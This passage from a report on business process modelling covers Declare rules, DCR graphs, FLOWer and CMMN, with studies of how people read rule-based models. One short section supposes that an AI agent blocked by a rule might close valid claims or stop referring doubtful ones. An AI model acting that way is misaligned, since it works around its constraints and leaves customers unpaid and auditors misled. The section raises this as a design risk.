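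The same method can test whether the rules guarantee another property. The software adds the opposite of the property as a temporary rule and looks for a permitted trace. To test whether evidence always comes before payment, it looks for a case with a payment and no earlier evidence. It finds V, P, N, so the rules don't guarantee this. To test whether F and P can occur in the same case, it requires both and finds no trace. Five activities make only ten pairs to test this way, and two of them, F with N and F with P, cannot occur together.

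These answers are exact, but they cover only which activities occur and in what order. A failed identity check satisfies "V before P" just as a successful one does, because the rule counts the activity regardless of its result.

The main difficulty is combining the rules. The automata for the three refund rules have three, two and four states, which makes 24 combinations. Many of these are equivalent, and the smallest combined automaton has only seven states. Unrelated rules simplify less. Ten response rules about ten separate pairs of activities need 1,024 states (2 to the power of 10), because the software has to track which follow-ups are outstanding. Twenty-five such rules need about 33.5 million.

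A company could avoid this growth by running a separate, small automaton for each rule. But separate automata would have let the clerk pay after the referral. They would have shown that a notice was owed, but not that the company could no longer send it.

Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Constraint-Based Workflow Models*, point out that even a flexible process definition may need to change with the business. The automaton provides a test, much like ADEPT's, for whether a case already under way can move to the new rules. The software replays the case's trace so far under those rules and moves the case if the trace ends in a marked state. A claim with the trace V, F, P would fail this test for the original fraud rule, even though it has not yet broken any rule permanently.

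### Flowcharts against rules

All this assumes that someone understands the rules well enough to write the right ones. In *Imperative versus Declarative Process Modeling Languages* (2012), Pichler, Weber and colleagues tested whether people understand rules as well as flowcharts. They drew four processes in both BPMN and ConDec, an earlier name for Declare, and made sure the two versions of each process meant the same. They replaced the activity names with random letters so that nobody could guess the answers from knowledge of the business.

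The researchers tested 28 students from Berlin and Innsbruck and analysed the answers of 27. Each student answered eight questions about each of two flowcharts and two declarative models. Half the questions were sequential, such as whether one activity must come directly before another. The other half were circumstantial, about the combination of conditions that leads to an outcome. Research on programming languages had suggested that flowcharts would suit the sequential questions and declarative models the circumstantial ones.

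| Questions | Flowchart: correct out of 4 | Declarative: correct out of 4 | Flowchart: minutes | Declarative: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 3.26 | 2.61 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Circumstantial | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.06 | 2.79 |
| Both types | 3.06 | 2.53 | 1.98 | 2.50 |

The students did better with flowcharts on both types of question, including circumstantial questions, where rules were expected to have the advantage. The overall differences in accuracy and speed were statistically significant.

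The comparison was not quite fair to Declare. Pichler and colleagues discovered afterwards that the students knew flowcharts fairly well but had at most limited experience of declarative models, and the results suggested that they were still learning the declarative notation during the experiment. The students worked unsupervised over a week, so their times are somewhat less certain. The study is reasonable evidence that a company switching its current staff from flowcharts to rules should expect more misreadings at first. It does not show whether people with equal training in both would still prefer flowcharts.

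### Single rules and combinations

To learn more about where readers go wrong, Haisjackl and colleagues asked people to think aloud while studying Declare models of real processes, such as fixing software bugs. All were academics with at least two and a half years of process modelling experience.

The nine participants in the first study tended to look for a starting point and then describe the process in order, as if reading a flowchart, although a declarative model need not have a single starting point. They had little trouble with most individual rules, but four of the nine read the precedence rule backwards. In the refund process, those four would have taken "P only after V" to mean that every verified customer must be paid. Haisjackl and colleagues suggest that the symbol for precedence misled them because it looks almost like a flowchart arrow.

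All the models contained hidden dependencies, but the participants mentioned or found one in only 8 of 36 readings. Five of those eight readings were of the smallest model. Some readers may have noticed a dependency but thought it too obvious to mention, so the researchers asked about hidden dependencies directly in a second study.

The second study had 18 participants, but its analysis excluded two because they did not know declarative modelling. The other 16 worked on two models with 12 to 24 activities and 18 to 25 rules.

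| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Give a trace that breaks the rules | 62 of 64 (97%) |
| Give the shortest permitted trace | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Give another permitted trace | 46 of 64 (72%) |
| Answer a question involving a hidden dependency | 50 of 64 (78%) |

A reader can construct a forbidden trace by breaking just one rule, but a permitted trace has to satisfy every rule, including those triggered by activities added along the way. One participant working on the bug-fixing model proposed a trace that ended with writing a test, and forgot that two rules between "write test" and "run test" required the test to run next. The most common error was forgetting an activity that had to occur at least once. All the participants answered simple questions about such rules correctly, so they understood the rules but forgot them while building the trace.

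The 78% figure for hidden dependencies is less reassuring than it looks, because participants could answer "true", "false" or "don't know", and a guess between the first two would be right half the time. When the researchers asked for examples of hidden dependencies, four of the 16 participants gave only correct ones, and five gave none at all.

People with more experience of declarative models tended to give more correct answers, a link that was not found for flowchart experience. This is only a rough indication because the study had 16 participants, but it gives a company some reason to train even its experienced modellers.

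Splitting a large model into sub-processes may also help. In the first study, readers left out 27 of 294 activities when the model was in one piece and 5 of 331 when it was split. *Evaluating Perceived Usefulness and Ease of Use of CMMN and DCR* (2021) describes a related analysis, also with nine participants, which found that splitting declarative models this way can make them easier to understand but needs care.

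### Pictures against text

If arrows mislead people used to flowcharts, a text version might work better. Haisjackl and Zugal (2015) tested this with nine students in Innsbruck in *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models*. The text version listed the activities and the rules, with an index showing which rules applied to each activity. Each student worked on one process as a diagram and another as text.

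The students answered 79% of questions correctly with diagrams and 74% with text. Text also took longer, on average 37 minutes compared with 28 for one process and 24 compared with 15 for the other, and the students rated it as more effort. They scored 67% with both formats on pairs of rules between the same two activities, where the researchers had expected text to help. With text, the students had to search three lists and combine the information in their heads, which seems to have hindered them more than the diagrams' confusing arrows did.

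With nine students, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance. For one of the processes the result was reversed, and students scored 82% with the text and 77% with the diagram. The difference in time was more consistent. The study also didn't test ordinary prose, because the lists gave the rules as formal expressions such as response(C, F).

Researchers are still working on better notation. Blasilli and colleagues (2026) describe current declarative notations as potentially overwhelming and confusing, especially for non-experts, and propose a new one called easyDeclare.

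### Working under rules with help from software

The people in these studies had to interpret the rules themselves. Weber, Reijers and colleagues (*The Declarative Approach to Business Process Execution*, 2009) gave people software that did part of this. They recruited students in Eindhoven and Innsbruck and analysed the results of 41. The students planned and carried out journeys in the Alaska Simulator, a program that used travel activities in place of business activities. One rule required two days of rest between diving and a sightseeing flight.

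Each student made one journey with few rules and another with many. A journey typically included 22 to 26 actions. After 25 minutes of exploring, the students had 20 minutes to plan and complete the journey and collect as many points as they could. The weather affected how many points an activity earned, so students might need to change a good plan on the way. A journey that ended with a broken rule scored zero.

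| Group and journey | Mean score, few rules | Mean score, many rules | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eindhoven, California | 3,477 | 2,279 | 0.125 |
| Eindhoven, Alaska | 5,148 | 5,117 | 0.643 |
| Innsbruck, California | 4,563 | 4,571 | 0.636 |
| Innsbruck, Alaska | 6,620 | 7,410 | 0.163 |

None of the four differences was statistically significant, and Weber and colleagues conclude that people can cope with widely varying numbers of rules. But the groups were small, with 8 to 13 students for each version of a journey, and in the first comparison the students with many rules scored about a third less on average. An experiment this small could miss a real effect, so although performance did not collapse with more rules, the number of rules may still matter.

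The simulator checked the plan after every action and pointed out any broken rule. Weber and colleagues think this help was probably essential, along with the ability to sketch a rough plan in advance, which every student did. They doubt that the result would hold for a system without such support, and name Declare as an example. A worker who can try out a plan first learns that F rules out P before making the referral, but one whose software only lists the next possible activities learns it afterwards.

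The journeys were also a substitute for office work, and one person ran each journey without having to coordinate with colleagues. *Handling Events During Business Process Execution*, by Weber, Pinggera and colleagues, later examined how well people working under rules deal with unforeseen events, a question this experiment left open.

### Ten professionals try the rules

Practitioners also had doubts. In 2013, Reijers, Slaats and Stahl reported in *Declarative Modeling* on a workshop with five consultants and five developers, who averaged more than 11 years of BPM experience. After an introduction, the participants did a pen-and-paper assignment using Declare and DCR graphs, another rule-based notation. They then discussed the methods and filled in a questionnaire.

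The participants produced correct solutions with both notations, which Reijers and colleagues take as a sign that declarative modelling can be taught. But the participants found the graphical symbols too academic and unintuitive, and the informal descriptions of the rules did not always help. Their opinions differed little between the two notations. The more experienced participants were more optimistic that the approach would be useful.

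The participants were more interested in combining rules with flowcharts than in giving up flowcharts. One participant remarked that a process always has at least some structured part. They saw a use for rules where a flowchart would become a tangle of arrows, or where workers need a lot of freedom. They also wondered how a company would obtain a set of rules. They wanted tools that would detect conflicting rules, derive missing ones and recommend what to do next.

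The preference of ten people at one workshop can't be generalized to the whole profession, and they judged the methods after a short exercise on paper, without using them at work. But their preference fits the experiments, because a hybrid keeps the flowchart for the part of the work that people already read well and leaves fewer rules to combine in the part that needs freedom.

### How far the results apply to software agents

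Haisjackl and colleagues attribute many of the errors to the limits of human working memory, which recent estimates put at three to five items. An automaton has no such limit and tracks the twenty-fifth rule as reliably as the first. If it combines all the rules, it also accounts for every hidden dependency.

A language model that receives the rules as text has to work out their combined effect itself, and nothing guarantees that it will do so at every step of a long case. We can't predict from the human experiments how often it would fail. A current model would probably see the problem with F and P if asked directly, but the problem is harder to notice in the middle of a claim, when nothing has raised the question. The improvement that Rabanser and colleagues saw in newer language models involved only four constraints, whereas the process models in the second study by Haisjackl and colleagues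 had at least 18 rules.

The company can have an automaton decide whether the rules allow each activity the agent proposes, rather than rely on the language model for this. Some recent systems enforce rules on language models this way. The company can also give the agent the list of possible activities before it chooses. The agent would do better still if it could test a whole plan, as in the Alaska Simulator, because a list of next steps doesn't show that a referral will make payment impossible.

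People still have to write the rules, so their limits matter as much as before. An automaton enforces an unintended restriction as strictly as an intended one. If the software blocked an honest customer's payment, a clerk might call a manager, but an agent told to settle valid claims might close the case instead, or stop referring doubtful claims because a referral always blocks the payment.

An auditor could easily miss the mistake, because every trace in the log would comply with every rule. The only sign would be that no customer whose claim went to the fraud team ever received a refund. To notice this from the rules alone, the auditor would have to combine two of them, which trained modellers in the experiments often failed to do.

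The company can make the auditor's task easier by having software show the consequences of each new rule before it takes effect. People handle single traces more easily than sets of rules, so a few examples of what the new rule forbids may be enough. For the original fraud rule, one example would be V, F, P, N, in which the company verifies a customer, refers the claim, pays and sends a notice. A manager would probably recognise this as the route a customer should take after the fraud team finds nothing wrong.

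## DCR graphs: a rule-based method used in Danish casework

Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graphs, like Declare models, allow everything their rules do not forbid, but software can run them without building an automaton. Danish companies and public authorities have used them in casework, so they offer some evidence of how well rule-based models work outside experiments.

In *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (2011), Hildebrandt and Mukkamala wanted users to see both the rules and the current state of a case in one diagram. Declare's software, by contrast, works from automata that look nothing like the designer's diagram.

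One example comes from cancer treatment in Danish hospitals. A doctor must sign the patient record after prescribing medicine, and may not sign an empty record. These two rules let the doctor write two prescriptions and sign once, which a fixed sequence would prevent. If the hospital adds a step in which a nurse gives the medicine, the designer only has to add rules for it.

### Three marks and five relations

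The boxes in a DCR graph are events, which usually stand for activities. By default, an event can happen at any time and any number of times. The software keeps three marks for each event:

- Executed: the event has happened at least once.
- Included: the event is currently part of the case.
- Pending: the event still has to happen before the case can close.

Together, these marks are the state of the case, called the marking. An excluded event cannot happen, and the software ignores it when it checks the rules for other events. A case can close when no included event is pending.

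Arrows between events represent the rules. The original version had four kinds of arrow, and *Designing a Cross-organizational Case Management System using Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt, Mukkamala and Slaats, 2011) uses five. The table applies these five to the refund process, where F stands for a referral to the fraud team and C for the team clearing the claim.

| Relation | Effect | In the refund process |
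|---|---|---|
| Condition | B cannot happen until A has happened | V is a condition for P |
| Response | When A happens, B becomes pending | N is a response to P; C is a response to F |
| Milestone | B cannot happen while A is pending | C is a milestone for P and for N |
| Include | When A happens, B joins the case | F includes C |
| Exclude | When A happens, B leaves the case | C excludes itself; P excludes itself |

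Because P excludes itself, a clerk cannot pay twice by mistake. If the bank rejects a payment, a rejection event can include P again so that the clerk can retry.

### A refund claim in three steps

At the start, every event except C is included. A clerk verifies the customer, doubts the receipt and refers the claim to the fraud team, which clears it.

| Latest event | Executed | Included | Pending | Possible next events | Can the case close? |
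|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | V, E, P, N, F | None | V, E, N, F | Yes |
| V | V | V, E, P, N, F | None | V, E, P, N, F | Yes |
| F | V, F | V, E, P, N, F, C | C | V, E, F, C | No |
| C | V, F, C | V, E, P, N, F | None | V, E, P, N, F | Yes |

The referral brings C into the case and makes it pending, which blocks both the payment and the notice. When the fraud team clears the claim, C is no longer pending and the clerk can pay. If the clerk refers the claim again, the block returns until the team clears it again. An ordinary condition between C and P would not restore the block, because the first clearance would satisfy it permanently.

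To find which events can happen next, the software runs the same short check on every event. The event must be included, all its included conditions must have happened, and none of its included milestones may be pending. For P, the software looks at V and C. After an event happens, the software updates the marks by following the arrows that leave that event.

A DCR engine needs far less state when a process has many separate obligations. Ten unrelated response rules need 1,024 states in Declare's combined automaton, while a DCR engine tracks them by switching ten pending marks on and off.

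### What the marking leaves out

The marking shows which events may happen now, but not whether the case can still finish. Suppose a manager adds a rule that the fraud team may clear a claim only after the company has notified the customer. If a clerk refers a claim before sending a notice, C has to wait for N, and N cannot happen while C is pending, so the case can never close. The marking would still have listed F as possible before the referral, whereas Declare's automaton would have removed it.

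To find such traps before the first case, software has to explore the reachable markings, much as a soundness checker explores the states of a flowchart. Hildebrandt and colleagues connected their tools to two existing model checkers to do this. The refund model in the table has only 56 reachable markings, but each new event can multiply that number by up to eight.

Exclusion can also weaken a rule without anyone noticing. Under the company's original fraud rule, a referred claim never leads to a notice. A designer might express this by making F and N exclude each other. Declare would block the payment after a referral, but in the DCR version the clerk can still pay. The payment makes N pending, but because N is excluded, the case can close without a notice. A DCR response therefore means that the second event must follow unless something excludes it.

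The model in the table has a related gap. If the fraud team finds that the receipt is forged, C never happens and the case stays open. The designer could add a refusal event that excludes both C and P. Excluding C alone would lift the block on payment.

### The trade union case system

Exformatics, a Danish software company, used DCR graphs to design a case system for LO, the umbrella organisation for most of Denmark's trade unions. Hildebrandt and colleagues joined the customer meetings as consultants and recorded LO's requirements in the graphs, alongside the usual diagrams and mock-ups.

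A case might begin with a member's complaint about an employer. LO must then agree on a meeting date with DA, the employers' organisation. LO proposes dates, DA accepts or suggests others, and this can continue indefinitely. In the graph, each proposal includes the other side's acceptance and makes it pending. The meeting cannot take place while an acceptance is pending, and either side's acceptance ends the negotiation. A flowchart could also show this loop, but the customer's rule that no meeting takes place during negotiations would be only implicit in its arrows.

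During the project, the researchers found that they needed a way to group events, so that one arrow could apply to a whole group, and tools for drawing and simulating models quickly. The paper is good evidence that DCR graphs can capture a customer's requirements. Exformatics was still developing the system when the researchers wrote the paper, so it doesn't show how well the finished software worked for caseworkers.

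### A mortgage lender that wanted examples

Exformatics later built a DCR engine into its products, but its customers did not write the models. Debois, Hildebrandt and colleagues explain in *Hybrid Process Technologies in the Financial Sector* that customers had so far seen the models as a technical detail of Exformatics' work. Exformatics wanted expert users to update and even create models themselves. In 2015 it explored this with BRFkredit, a mortgage lender with about 750 employees.

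BRFkredit had tried to introduce a small part of BPMN as a common notation, but most departments, including IT, found it unhelpful. Staff preferred their own diagrams, typically made in PowerPoint, which showed one successful route from start to finish and who did each step. When they needed more detail, they drew more routes. The company had listed over a thousand processes for granting mortgages, and updating them after a change in regulations or business requirements was a heavy burden.

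Exformatics proposed keeping the rules in one or a few DCR graphs and generating the examples from them. In its prototype, a user chooses a start, an end, and any activities that must or must not occur, and the software searches for the shortest permitted trace. For example, a manager could ask for an example of a loan application that needs an on-site appraisal, then show only the steps that involve the caseworker or the mobile consultant. The prototype could also draw the whole model as a flowchart, but Debois and colleagues found the result overwhelming.

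This approach lets people read single traces while the software handles the combinations of rules. However, the shortest trace may not be typical, and a few examples cannot show everything the rules allow. BRFkredit received the prototype well but was still evaluating it when the paper appeared, so the case is better evidence of what staff wanted than of whether the tool worked for them.

### Customers who wrote their own models

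KMD, a large supplier of software to the Danish public sector, went further and gave its customers the modelling tools. State bodies and universities use its WorkZone product, which has about 40,000 seats, to manage cases and documents. *Declarative Process Models in Government Centric Case and Document Management* (Nørgaard, Andreasen and colleagues, 2017) explains that the laws governing these bodies change substantially every 6 to 12 months and that KMD's existing workflows were expensive to maintain.

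KMD added Exformatics' DCR engine to WorkZone in less than two months. After each step, WorkZone sends the event to the engine and retrieves an updated list of possible or pending events. Customers began using the feature for contract management, map production, electrical safety inspections and taxi licences.

Experts in these fields could change models without IT specialists after fewer than ten hours of instruction. But they tended to write rather linear models, even though KMD's presentations had emphasised flexibility. Nørgaard and colleagues think customers should begin with simple, fairly linear processes and discover the other possibilities as they gain experience. Many of these processes may also have needed little flexibility. Some customers wanted a DCR process to start a fixed approval workflow in cases where managers needed to ensure equal treatment of citizens.

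KMD also found it useful to provide scenarios with its workflow models. Each scenario described one possible route step by step, and customers could use the scenarios to test a workflow before release and to train staff.

The reports on these projects come largely from people with a stake in the method. Hildebrandt helped to invent DCR graphs, Slaats worked for both the IT University of Copenhagen and Exformatics, and people from KMD, Exformatics and the university wrote the WorkZone paper. But they report some unwelcome findings, such as the linear models, which makes their accounts more credible. The WorkZone case is the strongest because an outside supplier put the engine into a commercial product and customers acquired it. It shows that a rule-based engine can run inside ordinary case software and that people without IT training can edit its models. However, the paper appeared soon after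 the release and does not compare errors, costs or processing times with those of the older workflows.

### Municipal staff and the text of the law

EcoKnow, a research project that began in 2017, brought DCR graphs to Danish municipalities. Kickbusch (2021), in *New digital tool helps caseworkers navigate complex legislation*, reports that it received DKK 16 million in public funding over four years. One aim was for municipal employees to write and maintain models of the law themselves, so that municipalities would not have to pay a supplier each time the law changed. *EcoKnow* (2020), by Hildebrandt, Abbad Andaloussi and colleagues, describes a trial in an operational setting with the municipality of Syddjurs. For the trial, the project developed an open-source case manager and the Highlighter, a tool that links passages of text to the matching parts of a DCR graph.

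Abbad Andaloussi (2021), in *A Framework for Enhancing the Modeling and Comprehension of Declarative Process Models*, reports how people read such a graph when they also have the legal text and a simulator on the screen. The graph modelled a section of the Danish social services act under which a municipality can offer someone 15 hours of assistance. Five employees from Syddjurs and ten academics each answered six questions while a camera-based device tracked their eye movements, then explained how they had worked. The researchers left two people out of the eye-tracking analysis because their data was poor.

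The municipal employees divided their attention mainly between the graph and the law, and most did not use the simulator. The academics focused on the graph and switched between it and the simulator almost twice as often as between it and the law. Many academics found the legal language hard to follow, while some employees struggled with the graph's arrows.

The kind of question mattered too:

| Question | Aids that people mainly used |
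|---|---|
| How are two activities related? | Graph, with the simulator to check what an arrow meant |
| Which of the permitted options should the caseworker choose? | Graph and legal text |
| May this course of events happen? | Graph and simulator |

A DCR graph alone is not enough to answer the second question, because its rules may permit both accepting and rejecting an application, and the reasons for choosing one or the other are in the law.

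The simulator let people try out a sequence without having to remember all the marks. Some used it to understand the graph and others to confirm an answer they already had. But a wrong click could mean starting again, and employees accustomed to heavy time pressure thought it would take too long in their daily work. Caseworkers may therefore skip the simulation even if their municipality relies on it to catch misunderstandings.

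Some employees also answered from common sense or experience. One said that a dissatisfied recipient could of course have a decision changed, although the graph did not allow it. Such an answer may be a misreading, or it may reflect a gap in the model. Several participants complained that the graph left out details in the law.

The study had no group without the aids, so it shows how people used them but not how much they improved the answers. It also tested reading models, whereas EcoKnow wanted employees to write them. In a separate experiment that Abbad Andaloussi describes, 17 beginners, including municipal employees, turned a written process description into a DCR graph with the help of the Highlighter. They used it mostly to mark activities and roles, and drew most of the arrows directly in the graph. Some had difficulty finding the words in the text that corresponded to a particular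 relation, since written procedures often leave their rules implicit.

The links were more useful for checking the result. Some participants used them to see whether they had covered every requirement, and thought they would help document why the model contained a rule. When a law changes, an employee could use such links to find which parts of the graph to review.

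## Case management: the FLOWer system and the CMMN standard

The Declare and DCR rules described so far refer to the activities in a case. Case management also uses the case's data, which the refund company needs to tell valid claims from unfounded ones.

### The blind surgeon

Van der Aalst, Weske and Grünbauer argue in *Case Handling* (2005) that workflow systems are rigid because they move each case between workers' in-trays along a fixed route. Workers see only the data for their current activity, which is known as context tunnelling, and may do only the work that has arrived in their in-tray. In a hospital run this way, a surgeon would operate without seeing the rest of the patient's record, and a physician could not order a blood test that the protocol left out.

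In a case handling system, a worker opens the whole case and can see any of its data that their permissions allow. Workers find cases by searching, such as for all claims above a certain amount that are ready for payment. A manager can therefore have permission to do a clerk's work without all of it appearing in the manager's in-tray.

### Fields and roles in FLOWer

The Dutch company Pallas Athena built these ideas into FLOWer. The designer still draws activities in a preferred order, but also lists the case's data fields and links them to activities. A mandatory field must have a value before its activity can finish. Workers can fill in a restricted field only while its activity is running, and a free field at any time.

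If a field is mandatory but not restricted, a worker may fill it in early. In a motor insurance example from van der Aalst and colleagues, the first three activities after registration begins have 5, 14 and 10 mandatory fields, and all 29 appear on one form. A worker who has the information can complete all three activities by filling in that form once.

Each activity also has three roles, which determine who may execute it, skip it or redo it. To redo an activity, a worker must first undo everything that came after it. The designer can block any of these actions by assigning it to a role called "nobody", which no worker holds.

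The refund company might choose these settings:

| Activity | Mandatory fields | May execute | May skip | May redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity (V) | Identity result | Clerk | Nobody | Clerk |
| Collect evidence (E) | Receipt; "claim valid?" | Clerk | Manager | Clerk |
| Pay (P) | Payment reference | Clerk | Nobody | Nobody |
| Notify (N) | Date of notice | Clerk | Nobody | Clerk |

Nobody may redo P, so a payment is final. After it, nobody can go back to V or E either, since that would mean undoing the payment first.

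The designer can also attach a condition to an activity. If the condition is false, the system bypasses the activity. With the condition "claim valid = yes" on P, a valid claim produces the trace VEPN and an invalid one produces VEN.

These settings let a company adjust planning freedom one activity at a time. If everyone may execute, skip and redo every activity, hardly any constraints remain. If nobody may skip or redo any activity, and every field is mandatory and restricted, FLOWer behaves much like an ordinary workflow system. A company could use the same roles for an AI agent, for example by letting it collect evidence but letting only a manager skip that step.

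### A refund that nobody can pay

The settings in the table can leave an honest customer unpaid. Suppose a manager skips the evidence step for a loyal customer, so the field "claim valid?" stays empty. In van der Aalst and colleagues' formal model of case handling, a condition on an empty field fails just as it would if the answer were "no", so the system bypasses the payment and moves on to the notice. The manager cannot reopen the payment because nobody may redo P.

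The manager could have avoided this by entering "yes" before skipping the step. Letting managers waive evidence, paying only valid claims and never reversing a payment each look sensible alone, but together they cause the problem. The hidden dependency in the Declare rules also came from a combination of rules.

Other traps involve the forms. Van der Aalst and colleagues warn that an activity can never finish if its form omits a field that is both mandatory for the activity and restricted to it. Software could find that mistake by comparing the list of such fields with the fields on the form.

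The skipped-evidence trap is harder to find because it depends on which fields have values at each point. The motor insurance model has 30 activities and 173 fields. Even a checker that recorded only whether each field was empty would have to handle 2^173 combinations, or about 10^52. It would have to group or ignore most of the data, as basic soundness checks do.

### FLOWer in Dutch offices

One of the first large users of FLOWer was UWV/Gak, part of the Dutch body that runs employee insurance schemes. Its complaints and appeals department used the system in all 25 branch offices. About 1,000 people used it to handle around 110,000 complaints and 15,000 appeals a year, in processes with many exceptions.

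These figures show that case handling could work on a large scale. They do not show how often staff skipped or redid activities, or whether their decisions improved. Van der Aalst and colleagues explain that FLOWer's customers were reluctant to release details of their processes. The account also comes partly from the seller, since Grünbauer worked for Pallas Athena.

In *The Case Handling Case*, a more critical assessment, Reijers, Rigter and van der Aalst point out that few researchers had studied context tunnelling, so it was uncertain how much harm it did. They expected case handling to reduce it, but only if the system held all the data about a case. That requirement is awkward for an organisation that already keeps customer records and payments in other systems.

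Reijers and Rigter describe an alternative at CJIB, a Dutch government agency with about 800 employees that collects fines. CJIB wanted more flexibility but stayed with a conventional workflow system, Staffware, whose maker agreed to extend it. One proposed extension was based on letting a case jump to another point in the flow. This way, CJIB could relax its flowchart without moving all its case data into a new system.

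### Building the same process twice

Flexibility might justify a new system if it also made processes easier to set up and change. *Workflow management versus case handling* (Mutschler, Weber and Reichert, 2008) tested whether it did in a controlled experiment with FLOWer and Staffware. *Modeling and Simulating Causal Dependencies on Process-aware Information Systems* (Mutschler, 2008) gives the full design and results.

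The participants were 48 computer science students in Innsbruck, working in 16 teams of three. Each team built software for refunding travel expenses. A traveller files a report, another employee checks it, and a supervisor approves it or sends it back. The teams first built the process for national trips and then changed it to add international trips, which a separate verification centre checks.

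Every team did all this twice, once with each system, and half the teams started with Staffware. The students logged their time with a stopwatch program, and the researchers tested every path through each finished process. Two teams made mistakes with the stopwatch, which left 14 for the analysis. The researchers compared teams in pairs of similar ability, one using Staffware and the other FLOWer.

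| Work | Median time saved with Staffware, first run | Median time saved with Staffware, second run |
|---|---|---|
| First implementation (national trips) | 43% | 29% |
| Later change (international trips) | 44% | 40% |
| Both together | 43% | 28% |

In a typical pair in the first run, the Staffware team needed a little under six hours for every ten the FLOWer team needed. Staffware kept its advantage for the later change, although one might expect the more flexible system to be easier to change. The exact percentages are uncertain because each run had only seven pairs. For the later change in the first run, the time saved with Staffware ranged from 16% to 56% across the middle half of the pairs, and the difference was not significant in the usual t-test but was significant in a simple sign test.

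The students also found Staffware easier to work with. In a questionnaire, 89% said the steps for building the process were clear or fairly clear with Staffware, compared with 19% for FLOWer. Every team was faster in the second run, whichever system it used. Most students attributed this to knowing the process better, and fewer attributed it to what they had learned about the tools.

The experiment favoured Staffware because expense approval is a fairly regular process and the students received its specification as activity diagrams, which look much like Staffware's own models. Mutschler acknowledges the resemblance but argues that companies commonly specify processes this way. The result may also reflect the quality of one product as much as the approach behind it.

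The experiment measured how long people took to build the system, but nobody then used it to handle unusual expense claims. The "change" it tested was a planned revision for new cases, whereas FLOWer's main attraction is that a clerk can depart from the normal route without any revision. A company with regular work should take the extra building time seriously. A company with many exceptions would also need to know how much that flexibility helps, which the experiment didn't measure.

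### CMMN: a standard for drawing cases

In 2014 the Object Management Group, which also maintains BPMN, published a standard for case management called Case Management Model and Notation (CMMN). The designer draws the available work and attaches rules for when each part can start or stop. *Analysis and Synthesis of Theoretical and Practical Implications of CMMN* (Bule and Polančič, 2025) describes the main elements, which the refund company could use as follows.

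| Element | Symbol | Refund model |
|---|---|---|
| Case plan: contains the whole case | Folder | "Refund claim" |
| Stage: a phase of the case | Rectangle with cut-off corners | "Check the claim", containing V, E and F |
| Task: a unit of work | Rounded rectangle | V, E, P, N |
| Discretionary task: optional work | Rounded rectangle with a dashed outline | F, refer to the fraud team |
| Milestone: a target for the case | Rectangle with semicircular ends | "Claim decided" |
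| Sentry: a rule for starting or stopping | Small diamond on another element's edge | On P, N and the milestone |
| Case file item: data or a document | Page with a folded corner | Receipt, verdict, amount, payment reference |

A sentry can refer to an event, a condition or both. For example, a payment might start when the company decides a claim (the event), if the verdict is "valid" (the condition). A white diamond marks a rule for starting, and a black diamond marks a rule for stopping. Lines can show the reader which element a sentry depends on, but they do not affect how the case runs.

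The dashed outline shows planning freedom without requiring the designer to draw a separate route for each choice. For example, a clerk may refer a claim to the fraud team or leave that task out. An exclamation mark shows that a task is required, and a hash sign shows that it can be repeated.

### One diagram with two sets of rules

A sentry's condition is part of the model but does not appear in the diagram, so two companies could have identical refund diagrams but treat the same customers differently.

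In both companies, the milestone "Claim decided" occurs when a clerk enters a verdict. A line runs from the milestone to the diamond on P, and the diamond on N has no line. The rules behind those two diamonds differ:

- Company A pays when the claim is decided and the verdict is "valid". It sends a notice once the file contains a verdict.
- Company B pays when the claim is decided and the amount is below €500. It sends a notice once the file contains a payment reference.

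Company B's designer took "decided" to mean "approved", and assumed that a notice always concerns a payment.

| Claim | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| €80, valid | Payment and notice | Payment and notice |
| €80, unfounded | Notice only | Payment and notice |
| €900, valid | Payment and notice | Neither |
| €900, unfounded | Notice only | Neither |

The companies agree on only one of the four claims. A manager could discover this by opening each diamond's properties or running all four claims through the software. But a manager who approves the diagram at a meeting would not see that company B pays unfounded claims.

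BPMN also leaves some details to text and software settings. A designer can label the arrow to a payment "valid" but give it the wrong condition. Even so, the flowchart would normally have a gateway with one arrow to the payment and another around it, so a reader would still see that some claims go unpaid.

### Camunda builds for CMMN and then stops

Camunda, a company known for its BPMN software, saw enough promise in CMMN to start building for it before the standard came out. Deehan, writing from inside the company in *How CMMN never lived up to its potential*, reports that most of its roughly 25 employees at the time worked on CMMN in some way, and that one joined the group that wrote the standard.

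Camunda released a CMMN engine, the software that runs the models, in 2014. It expected other companies to supply the modelling tools, as they had for BPMN. Few customers took up the engine, and some said they did not want to buy a modelling tool from a second vendor. Camunda then built its own, but use still did not grow. Customers next asked for the administration tools they had for BPMN, to see the state of running cases. Camunda built those too, with little effect on use.

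The company also offered training and promoted CMMN in conference keynotes. After a few years without much uptake, it stopped adding features and only maintained the existing ones. Most of its CMMN users rebuilt their cases in BPMN. Deehan says other vendors were also leaving the market.

Customers' cases turned out to be more predictable than the standard's supporters had expected. Even the most complex ones had many predictable parts, which CMMN handled badly, so a team would need BPMN as well. Many teams doubted that CMMN's extra features were worth learning a second notation. Czepa, Tran and colleagues (2017) also report that case management in practice often still needs fixed flows. Some of them worked for ISIS Papyrus, which sells case management software, so even people with a commercial interest in case management agree with Camunda on this point.

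CMMN was also hard to learn. People in Camunda's training courses did not know where to start reading a diagram, much like the Declare readers who looked for a first activity. They also had trouble predicting what a model would do, because a reader could not tell when a sentry would take effect unless the designer had added a note. Camunda's founders made the same complaint when they removed the CMMN chapter from their book *Real-Life BPMN* in 2019, calling a CMMN model, with some exaggeration, "kind of a graphical bullet point list".

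Deehan considers whether customers had rejected Camunda's software rather than the CMMN standard. Around the same time, Camunda built tools for DMN, a standard for writing business decisions as tables, following the same plan as for CMMN, and DMN succeeded. This makes poor marketing or engineering a less likely explanation for CMMN's failure. But companies that already used BPMN had less to gain from CMMN, which overlaps with it, than from DMN, which adds something BPMN largely lacks.

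Camunda's customers were also not neutral testers, because they had come to a BPMN vendor and many already knew BPMN. CMMN had to be useful enough to justify the effort of learning it. A company with no experience of either notation might have chosen differently. Deehan gives no adoption figures, and Camunda has a commercial interest in concluding that BPMN is enough. But Camunda had spent several years and much of a small company's effort on CMMN, so it also had good reason to want CMMN to succeed.

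### Optional work in BPMN

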